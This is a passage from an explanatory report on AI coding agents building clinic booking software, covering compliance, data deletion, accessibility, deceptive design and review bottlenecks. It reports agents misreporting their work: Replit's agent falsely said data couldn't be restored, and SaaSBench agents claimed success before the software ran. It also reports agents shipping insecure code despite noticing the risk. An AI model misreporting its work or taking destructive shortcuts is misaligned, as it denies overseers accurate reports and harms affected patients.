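Even with the sentence, no login service had a place to add multi-factor login, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The services also lacked protective settings for browser cookies, though this failure is debatable because they didn't use cookies. None of the six included a way to remove the account of somebody who has left. A clinic that asked for a "SOC 2 compliant" login might therefore have no quick way to shut out a dismissed receptionist. The researchers conclude that people have to ask for such controls by name.

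### Flaws the first checklist missed

The researchers also looked for actively dangerous code. They first checked the 16 programs by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 for four mistakes, such as storing passwords unprotected, and found none. Suspecting the list was too short, they added five more kinds of mistake, searched the same files again and found three serious flaws. Fable 5's upload page ran in a debugging mode that could let a stranger run commands on the server, and it let anyone download documents without logging in. Opus 4.8's upload page had the same download flaw and also listed every user's name and email address.

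The paper refers to three vulnerable programs, but the three flaws were in two programs. A fourth flaw appeared later in Opus 5's database code, which by default would delete the database without a final backup. All four came from requests without the SOC 2 sentence, and none remained in the versions with it. Because the researchers added the five kinds of mistake to their analysis after reading the code, the first three flaws are good evidence that such mistakes happen but weak evidence of how often.

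A simple scanner that searched the code for text patterns did the first round of scoring. It credited the 16 programs with 157 of 216 items, and the researchers raised the total to 169 after checking its results by hand. A second AI, which wasn't told which model had written each program, credited them with 172. Its scores differed from the scanner's on 27 items, 21 of which only the AI credited.

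The scanner's mistakes were often false alarms about careful code. One program contained a rule that rejected connections from 0.0.0.0/0, the setting that would open a database to the whole internet, and the scanner matched the text and reported an open database. It also failed to flag Opus 5's missing backup, because the code calculated that setting from another value instead of stating the dangerous value directly. A clinic that scans its Terraform files for 0.0.0.0/0 would also miss values set indirectly, so it should scan the final configuration that Terraform calculates. The researchers didn't test commercial scanners, which may do better.

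The scanner's failures were checked more thoroughly than its passes, so some of the scores may be too high. The scores also measure compliance with Vanta's interpretation of SOC 2, so a score of 100% doesn't guarantee that a program would pass an audit. A program that scores 47% might still pass, because an auditor may accept a different safeguard.

Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, and one item is worth about 7 or 8 points. The average gain on the login service comes from a single item in one model's program, so it could easily be chance. The gains on the storage tool and the upload page were usually five or more items, which is too many to dismiss as chance. They also agree with Farinha's finding that a short reminder about security helps. But Vanta tested models from only one company, and each started in an empty folder, which may have made the task look like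 a demonstration.

Vanta benefits if companies believe that AI-written code needs compliance checks. It has published its prompts, scoring rules and all 24 programs, so anyone can rescore the programs. It also offers a file of instructions for coding agents, generated from a company's own SOC 2 controls, but hasn't yet tested whether the file works.

### Anna asks the clinic to delete her data

Suppose the clinic is in Germany, and Anna, who has moved to another city, asks it to delete everything it has about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her this right in certain cases, such as when the clinic no longer needs the data. The right doesn't cover data that another law requires the clinic to keep, and German doctors must keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. The clinic has one month to answer, or up to three for a difficult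 request. If it refuses any part, it must explain why and tell Anna where she can complain.

An agent that builds a "delete patient" button might start with this command:

```sql
DELETE FROM patients WHERE id = 381;
```

PostgreSQL will normally reject the deletion because rows in the appointments table refer to patient 381. The agent can get rid of the error by adding `ON DELETE CASCADE` to the link between the tables, which makes the database delete those rows as well. The button then works, but it destroys records the clinic is legally required to keep and misses the copies of Anna's data in other places.

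| Where the data is | What probably happens to it | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Login account, phone number, reminder settings | The clinic deletes it | Whether Anna still owes money |
| Future appointments | The clinic cancels and deletes them | Whether Anna understands that she will lose them |
| Past visits and the reasons for them | The clinic keeps what belongs to the treatment record | Whether a reason that Anna typed while booking belongs to it |
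| Payments | The clinic keeps them for as long as tax law requires | Which details tax law covers |
| Replies saved with request keys, and messages waiting in a queue | The clinic deletes them | How long the system should keep them for any patient |
| Logs of who opened her record | They expire on their normal date | How long the clinic needs them to investigate misuse |
| Backups | They expire on their normal date | How long to keep backups |
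| Copies at the login, email and payment companies | The clinic asks for their deletion | Which copies those companies must keep |

If criminals encrypt the database ten days after the clinic deletes Anna's account, and the clinic restores a backup made before the deletion, her account comes back. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, accepts that changing a backup may be unwise. In that case, an organisation should keep track of deletion requests and apply them again after restoring a backup. The clinic could store a list of deleted patient numbers separately from its backups, and an agent could write and test the program that repeats the deletions.

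The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) shows how often organisations mishandle requests to delete personal data. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities questioned organisations about these requests, and 764 organisations replied. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedure was missing, incomplete or out of date. Some organisations believed closing a user's account was the same as deleting their data, and a builder who asks an agent for a "delete my account" button could easily make the same mistake. Others only masked names or replaced them with codes, which doesn't count as deletion.

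Most of the organisations had received no deletion requests in the previous two years, and the small ones among them rarely had a procedure for handling one. The authorities contacted nearly 8,000 organisations, and some may not have replied for fear of an investigation, so the situation could be worse than the answers suggest.

An agent could find Anna's data, fill in the table and draft the reply within minutes. It could also record what the clinic deleted and when, and the EDPB lists automatic proof of deletion among its good practices. But the clinic's owners are responsible for the decisions in the last column, and the EDPB recommends involving legal or compliance staff in any refusal. A small clinic would probably ask an outside adviser once and apply the answers to later requests. Somebody also has to confirm that the request came from Anna, because a hostile ex-partner could use a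 fake one to cancel her appointments.

The GDPR may change soon. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending it, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the present rules continue to apply.

In the United States, the clinic would come under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The government proposed much stricter HIPAA security rules in January 2025. It has since moved its target date for finishing them from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The old rules apply until then.

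### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The GDPR requires the clinic to report most leaks of patient data to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering them. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) adds duties for companies that supply hardware or software in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and the full security requirements follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

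The reporting rules apply when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident. If the maker of the firewalls that attackers took over in October sells them in the EU, it would have had to send the early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack.

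The clinic's booking page is probably outside the act, which excludes websites that don't support the working of a digital product. But if a company sells clinics a booking app for phones, the act covers both the app and the company's server software and database that it depends on. An agent could turn the booking page into an app in an afternoon, and the company would then have new legal duties. A clinic that gives patients a free app should ask a lawyer, because software can count as a commercial product even if nobody pays for it.

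An agent can watch the logs at night and draft the early warning, but a person still has to judge whether a strange log entry is an attack and answer the authorities' questions afterwards. Companies send their reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the site has no API for submitting them. The guide also warns that the site counts the 72 hours for the second report from the early warning, whereas the legal deadline runs from when the company became aware of the problem. A company that relied on the site's clock could send that report a day late.

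### Who pays when software injures somebody

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules on liability for defective products, which expressly include software for the first time. It applies to products that come onto the market or into use after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, and many web pages still give that date, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. An agent relying on the old text would wrongly conclude that a program first put into use on 9 December isn't covered.

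Each member state has to put the EU Product Liability Directive into its own law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version covers apps and the loss of data. According to Pliauskaite (2024) in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, the rules also apply to software that customers use over the internet.

Suppose a company sells the booking system to Anna's clinic, and the program matches her with the wrong patient record. The doctor sees no allergies listed and prescribes penicillin, which makes Anna seriously ill. To claim compensation from the company, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

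Proving a software defect is hard for a patient, so the directive lets the court order the company to hand over relevant evidence if her claim is plausible. If the company doesn't, the court will presume that the product was defective. It will also presume this if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and would want good records of its tests and changes to do so.

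The company can't avoid liability by pointing out that an agent wrote the code, because liability doesn't depend on fault. It also can't use a contract clause to limit Anna's claim. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover a leak that causes none of these, though patients may be able to claim compensation under the GDPR. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. PHP's volunteers would therefore not be liable for a flaw in PHP, but a company that built the flawed version into its product could be.

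The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A clinic could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of its booking system if its receptionist built it with an agent, or if the clinic bought it and then had an agent change it substantially. A few hours of work with an agent may move liability for an injury from a software company to the clinic, which should at least ask whether its insurance covers this.

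Courts haven't yet had a chance to decide whether the company behind the coding agent would share the liability. In October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### How much of compliance AI can take over

There is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of compliance. In Vanta's experiment, one sentence was enough to bring in nearly all the controls on three of the four tasks. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) proposes turning regulations into programs that check for compliance. Agents can also draft policies, collect settings and logs every night, and remind the manager about the next restoration test. These tasks probably account for most of the hours spent on compliance.

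A program can only check one interpretation of a rule. Vanta's researchers acknowledge that other people could translate the same SOC 2 criterion into different technical requirements, and lawyers also disagree about which data a clinic must keep. The EDPB criticises organisations that apply the exceptions to deletion automatically, without considering each case. It can also be unclear what is good enough to satisfy accessibility law.

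The work that needs a person can still be small. A clinic has to make the eight decisions about deletion once and review them occasionally, and an agent can then handle ordinary requests like Anna's. A disputed request would go to a person, for example when two separated parents disagree about their child's records. For a small clinic, this might take a few hours a year. The owners can't delegate the responsibility, because regulators and courts will hold the clinic to account whether or not anyone read what the agent produced.

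Agents sometimes report things that aren't true. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data, and agents in SaaSBench announced success before the software was running. An agent's statement that it has tested the backups is therefore poor evidence. The clinic should take its evidence from the database service's records, keep the logs where the agent can't change them, and have somebody read a sample of them.

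## Making the application usable

Booking software can pass every check in an audit and still be so confusing that patients give up and phone the clinic. Designers measure this with the task completion rate, the share of people who finish a task. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI home-search tools, calls it the most direct measure of an interface's effectiveness and cites an industry average of 78%. At that rate, 22 of every 100 patients who tried to book online would fail.

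### Order, errors and changes of mind

If the manager asks an agent for a booking form, the form will probably work. But it may ask for the reason for the visit and the card number before it shows any free slots, so a patient enters all of that before learning that the doctor has nothing until next month. Some patients want their own doctor and others want the earliest slot, and the first step should probably let them choose. The receptionists know this from taking calls, but a builder who hasn't talked to them or watched a few patients has to guess what patients want.

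Error messages depend on the same knowledge. "Payment failed" leaves patients wondering whether they still have the appointment slot, so a better message would be "Your bank declined the card. We'll hold 10:20 for five more minutes", which lets them know they have time to try another card.

People also make mistakes and change their minds. A patient who booked Tuesday but wants Thursday needs a way to move the appointment. If the program offers only cancellation, the patient may have to pay the late fee, or somebody else may take the Thursday slot first. Ordinary tests would miss all of these faults, because every button works as coded.

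### Booking with a screen reader

Carla is blind and uses a screen reader, a program that speaks the contents of the screen. She moves between fields with the Tab key. Part of the clinic's form might look like this in code, after she has left out a digit:

```html
<div>Mobile number</div>
<input id="phone">
<div class="error">Invalid input</div>
<div onclick="book()">Book</div>
```

A sighted patient sees the words "Mobile number" above the box. Nothing in the code connects the two, so Carla may hear only "edit text, blank". The last line looks like a button but is a block of text that reacts to mouse clicks, and the Tab key skips it. If she manages to send the form, the error appears on the screen but is not read aloud, so she may believe she has an appointment.

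```html
<label for="phone">Mobile number</label>
<input id="phone" type="tel" aria-invalid="true"
       aria-describedby="phone-error">
<p id="phone-error">Enter all 10 digits, for example 212 555 0143.</p>
<button>Book appointment</button>
```

The label now belongs to the field, and the attribute `aria-describedby` makes the screen reader read the error aloud along with the label. Carla can reach a real button with Tab and press it with Enter. After a failed attempt, the program should also move the keyboard focus, the place where the next keystroke takes effect, back to the phone field. Tab normally follows the order of the code, so if a designer rearranges the form using only visual styling, Carla will still move through it in the old order.

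Patients with poor eyesight need enough contrast between text and background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard, define the contrast ratio as

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 1.05/0.05, or 21. At level AA, the level that laws usually require, ordinary text needs at least 4.5. A pale grey that designers like for hints, #999999, has a luminance of about 0.32 and scores only 2.8 on white. The slightly darker #767676 just passes.

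### What automatic checkers can detect

| Part of the form | What a checker can detect | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A field or button without a name | Whether the name tells the patient enough |
| Keyboard order | Some elements that the keyboard can't reach | Whether the order makes sense |
| Focus after an error | Usually nothing | Whether the patient notices the error and can correct it |
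| Colour contrast | Most text on a plain background | Text over a photograph |

An agent could write a test that enters a short phone number and checks where the focus goes, but someone has to ask for it.

A checker accepts a field labelled "Field 1", even though the label doesn't tell the user what to enter. In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) used AI judges to look for such uninformative labels in 300 generated pages and counted 541 faults, more than half of them vague buttons and links. When they planted 721 faults to test the judges, each judge found between 80% and 92%. AI can therefore do some of the checking in the right-hand column. But the four human experts who rated a sample of page elements often disagreed, for instance over whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with only one form. Watching Carla use the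 page would show whether its labels are clear enough for this clinic.

### Accessibility errors in generated websites

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites for three projects, using four models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A script then used each site as a visitor would, while three automatic tools checked the pages for accessibility. Eighty sites passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility errors. The average site had about 80 faulty elements, and every site had text with too little contrast.

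The project most like the clinic's system was a meal planner with forms and a calendar. It averaged 145 faulty elements, the most of the three projects, and 27 of its 30 versions had form fields without reliable labels.

The agents spent about half their steps checking their work, yet none ran an accessibility check. The model mentioned accessibility at least once in 39 of the 81 runs whose reasoning the researchers could read. Deng and colleagues similarly saw agents acknowledge a security risk and deliver the insecure code anyway. Setting the models to reason for longer made no significant difference.

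Three blind testers also tried one site from each project. The checkers had flagged 15 elements on the meal planner, and the testers reported five to ten problems each. On a travel site with 25 flagged elements, they reported only two or three. Three sites are too few to establish a pattern, but a checker's count may be a poor guide to how hard a site is to use. The testers came from a mailing list for blind programmers, so many blind patients would probably have more trouble.

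People also build inaccessible websites. The accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) found errors on 94.8% of the million most popular home pages, and 34.2% of their form fields lacked a proper label. Ott reports in *This Still Not for Everyone* that the share of pages with errors rose to 95.9% in 2026. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) notes that WebAIM considers AI-assisted coding a likely contributor, but pages also became more complex, and WebAIM's scans can't identify which code AI wrote. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Human or LLM?* that two older models often wrote more accessible code than people did. AI may be no worse than the average web developer, but a clinic needs a more accessible application than the average developer builds.

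### What happens when somebody asks for accessibility

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval Report* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility") measures how much instructions help models build accessible pages. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each built 32 pages or page components five times. A result passed only if the automatic checks found no errors.

| What the agent received | Results that passed | Input tokens per result |
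|---|---|---|
| No mention of accessibility | 12% | 70,000 |
| One sentence | 37% | 78,000 |
| A basic set of instructions | 60% | 105,000 |
| A skill | 82% | 187,000 |
| A skill and a review round | 86% | 383,000 |

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, determine much of the cost. Fairchild's *AI-generated accessibility, an update* reports that one sentence, "All output MUST be accessible", tripled the pass rate for about 11% more input tokens.

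Huq and colleagues got less encouraging results when they rebuilt 24 of their sites with each of two popular skills. A general accessibility skill reduced the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4.6%, and one made for contrast reduced it to 4.0%. No site became free of errors, probably because these were whole websites tested with three checkers. The number of problems the blind testers reported fell only from 38 to 32.

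The general skill also lowered the average functional score from 97 to 78, and the meal planner's score from 93 to 62.5. Identical runs without a skill differed by about seven points on average, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Farinha's security requirements had a similar side effect. The contrast skill, which had a much narrower purpose, lowered the score by only three points.

Most of the detected errors are easy to fix. Low contrast made up 83% of the violations in AIMAC, a benchmark of pages generated by 37 models, and 89% of those that the standard checker found in Microsoft's test. An agent that ran a checker by default could correct nearly all of these on its own. But almost all of the 50 most popular accessibility skills that Huq and colleagues examined run only when the user asks for them, and a clinic manager who has never heard of WCAG may not know to ask.

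### Legal duties

In the United States, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. It covers many clinics, because even Medicare Part B payments count, according to Reed Smith's *OCR extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Section 504*. Their websites and apps will have to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. In May, the federal health department (HHS) postponed the deadlines in its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). They are now 11 May 2027 for organisations with 15 or more employees and 10 May 2028 for smaller ones, according to Mondaq's *Health and Human Services Follows Department of Justice's Lead*. The requirement also covers software that a clinic gets from another company. Clinics must already make reasonable modifications for disabled patients, which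 might mean booking for Carla by phone.

The Americans with Disabilities Act also covers clinics run by a city or county. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the Act's web accessibility deadlines too. They are now 26 April 2027 for governments serving at least 50,000 people and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones, according to CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*.

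The European Accessibility Act has applied in the EU since 28 June 2025, according to the EU Tourism Platform's *Accessibility for all* (2025). Kilroy and Mackey's *EU accessibility deadline* explains that the act covers e-commerce and that member states enforce it through their own laws. A page where patients book and pay may count as e-commerce, so a German clinic should ask a lawyer whether the act applies. Businesses with fewer than ten employees and less than €2 million in revenue are exempt, according to *EAA*, a guide to the act.

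### Designs that work against the user

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, steer people toward choices that benefit the provider at their expense. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, had four AI models generate 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels and sign-up forms. Trained designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The rate was 6% for search panels but 82% for pages where customers cancel a membership. Some of these pages listed everything the customer would lose, and the most extreme offered only a "pause" button.

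The rate was 52.5% when the request mentioned nobody's interests and 68.3% when it listed business goals such as maximising sales. A clinic manager who asks for a page that "keeps cancellations low" might therefore get one that makes patients feel guilty about cancelling or hides the cancel button. A patient who can't cancel may not turn up, leaving the slot empty.

The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. About a fifth of the designs counted used colour to encourage action, such as a bright red button, which many people would consider ordinary marketing. A sign-up form without a privacy policy also counted, although a complete website might link to one elsewhere on the page. The models date from 2025, and the study gives no comparable rate for human designers. In a smaller follow-up, the rate fell from 54% to 39% with instructions based on human values, such as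 informed consent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Accessibility checkers are not designed to find such tricks. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a small model to look for them. The clinic could also compare how many steps it takes to book and to cancel.

### Preference votes and completed tasks

Several rankings of AI-generated designs come from votes. Design Arena shows people two designs, asks which they prefer and converts the votes into chess-style ratings. UI-Bench and *FigmaEval* (2026) use designers as judges, without telling them which system made which design.

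The voters are often unlike the eventual users. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people, all of whom had taken at least an introductory course in interface design, each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens. A vote also doesn't show whether the voter could have used the page. *PerceptUI* (2026) found that AI judges looking at screenshots of generated websites often chose differently from people, which suggests that some preferences depend on how well a page performs the task.

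Few studies count how many people complete a task on an AI-generated interface. Huq and colleagues gave blind testers tasks but reported the number of problems, not the completion rate, and a review cited in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* found that research on AI and accessibility rarely involves disabled users. *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (2025) uses AI agents instead of people to attempt the tasks. An agent can find a button that does nothing, but its success is weak evidence that an anxious patient with an old phone will succeed.

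### More versions to try, but no more patients

Agents make it easy to follow Brooks's advice on prototyping. The clinic could try one form that starts with the doctor, one that starts with the date and one that asks what the visit is for. If a patient gets stuck in the morning, an agent can change the form before the next patient tries it in the afternoon.

AI can also remove some faults before any patient sees the form. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared AI models with human usability experts on the same prototype. The AI worked faster and raised fewer false alarms than the experts, but both missed most of the problems.

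Patients still have to find the remaining faults. If a fault trips up one patient in three, there is an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) that it will trip up at least one of five testers. If it trips up one in 20, the chance is only 23%. Testing three versions with five new patients each, for half an hour per patient, takes seven and a half hours, however quickly the agent built them, and requires someone who can watch without helping.

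The clinic then has to interpret what it saw. If older patients do best with one question per screen and younger ones find that tedious, someone must decide whose difficulty matters more. The accessibility specialist Gustafson argues in *Can Your AI Pass the Accessibility Test?* that AI accelerates whatever process a team already has. A clinic that never watches its patients will therefore use AI to produce more guesses about what they need.

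Patients' time is limited, but that probably won't restrict the testing of a single form much. Seven and a half hours is manageable, and the clinic has a waiting room full of suitable testers, though it may have to look harder for blind patients and pay them for their time. A company that changes its product every day can't test every change this way, so it has to choose which ones to show to users. After launch, an agent can report at which step people abandon a booking, and the receptionists who answer the phone will often hear why.

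## Reviewing changes and answering for them

A booking form that patients find easy will still keep changing, and any change can break something that works. Somebody has to decide that each change is safe before it goes live.

Suppose the clinic asks its agent to add a way for patients to move an appointment, so they no longer have to cancel it and book again. The feature works, but it has two faults. The reminder program stored the time when Anna booked, so if she moves her appointment, it will still text her about the old time. Patients can also avoid the late fee by moving tomorrow's visit to next month and then canceling it.

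A pull request shows the lines that changed. The reminder program isn't among them, so the reviewer has to remember that it exists. A reviewer who knows the clinic's fee rules might notice the loophole, but could miss it when tired.

Automated tests would miss both faults. The agent's new tests move an appointment and check the new time, and the old tests check that a booking triggers a reminder. A test that moves an appointment and then reads the reminder would fail, but nobody needed one before the feature existed.

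An AI reviewer can search the whole project in minutes, so it has a good chance of finding the stored time. It might also notice the loophole, but it can't tell whether the clinic minds unless the clinic has written down its policy.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the team watches for problems before giving it to everyone. This works well for a service with millions of users. But if the clinic has 200 appointments a day and gives the new version to 5% of patients, a fault that affects one booking in 500 will appear about once every 50 days. Neither of the two faults here produces an error message, so the first sign of trouble would probably be Anna arriving on the wrong day.

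### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed software company told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

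The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

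It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. They estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.5 at the usage levels of April 2026. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and they can't tell from the data whether better AI caused it. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The gain was 12% and not statistically significant in code projects started before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones.

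The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
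|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month. Nearly all the additional pull requests were either approved by a person without comment or not reviewed by a person. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

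After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

Two coarse measures showed no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But when an agent can write a repair in minutes, a team has less reason to undo a faulty change, so the share could fall even if faults became more common. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the data don't show whether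 the bugs were old or new. He and colleagues say they can't rule out defects, outages or code that is harder to maintain.

This is one company with generous budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. But its trouble with review seems to be common. Osmani cites data from Faros in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up, not to anyone deciding to stop reviewing. In *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews.

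### What happens to agents' code after merging

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026, recording whether and why later changes altered or removed them. Lines written by agents and by people were altered or removed at similar overall rates, but bug fixes altered or removed agents' lines about 51% more often. After 180 days, bug fixes had touched 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

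People made more than half of those fixes to agents' code, and agents made the rest. In projects with more agent-written code, corrections also made up a larger share of the next month's changes. Automatic scanners found 14% more possible security weaknesses per line in agents' code, and the number of serious ones per line was 51% higher.

Two studies of slightly older agents are more favourable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for signs that somebody had reverted (undone) a change within 90 days of its merge.

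| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the figure for people. The method looks only at the file that each pull request changed most and identifies reverts by their descriptions, so some of the reverts it counted may have undone a different change to the same file. Pull requests from agents were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern (2.9% against 4.6%). Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, probably in part because its pull requests were about eight times as long as the others.

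*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely.

The studies disagree partly because they cover different agents, projects and months, and because they measure different things. For example, a change may need a three-line bug fix even though nobody would want to undo it. Tasks also weren't assigned at random. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined jobs, so agents and humans could have equal bug rates overall but different rates on equally hard work. Some of the "human" code in all these studies probably also came from AI tools that left no trace, which would make the two groups look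 more alike than they are.

On this evidence, an agent's merged change is about as safe as a person's or moderately less safe, so the number of faults will probably grow at least as fast as the number of changes.

Xia and Miller also asked why agents' code lasted better in some projects than in others. Of the six project characteristics they tested, only the share of pull requests merged without review made a significant difference. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, the rate at which later changes replaced agents' lines, relative to the rate for people's lines, rose by about 6%. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too. All six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

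### What Google DeepMind's 88% includes

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, AI was completing 91.3% of the lab's code changes by September, but only 11.9% of pull requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core parts by hand.

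The 88% therefore includes an engineer who typed three short corrections and one who rewrote a module. If the two percentages count the same kind of change, AI wrote roughly four in five of the changes under a person's direction. The figure shows that people are still involved in most changes, but not how much of their time this takes.

It also doesn't measure review, because a person may read an autonomous change line by line or approve a heavily steered one without looking at the result. Google says human developers review its AI-generated code, which made up 75% of its new code by the spring, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

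Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both can be true, because an engineer who has to steer every change may still finish many more changes.

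### Twenty-five changes a day

Suppose a small company sells the booking system to many clinics, and its engineers need 30 minutes on average to review a change. Ten changes a day take five hours. If agents raise the number to 25, review takes 12.5 hours. If the engineers have only five hours a day for review, the team falls behind by 15 changes a day, and 75 are waiting after a five-day week.

The company could let low-risk changes go live automatically once they pass the tests. If 60% of the changes qualify, only ten a day need a human reviewer, and review time drops back to five hours a day. But low-risk changes are probably also the quickest to review. If they take ten minutes each and the others take an hour, the average is still 30 minutes, but the remaining ten changes take ten hours to review instead of five.

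| Changes a day | Changes a person reviews | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 25, with 60% passing automatically, all equally long to review | 10 | 5 |
| 25, with 60% passing automatically, low-risk changes quicker to review | 10 | 10 |

In the last case the company needs two reviewers instead of one, even though most changes no longer go through review.

The policy's main danger is that a person or program must judge a change's risk before anyone has reviewed it. The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk. The firewall rule that opened a database to the whole internet was one line, and a change that lets receptionists read the reasons for visits is also one line. With 15 automatic releases a day, the company would release about 315 unread changes in a month of 21 working days. If it misjudged 2% of them, about six risky changes a month would reach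 patients without review.

The engineers would also know their own program less well. Reviewing one another's code teaches a team how the system fits together. After a year of automatic releases, the engineer who responds to an outage may be reading the faulty code for the first time.

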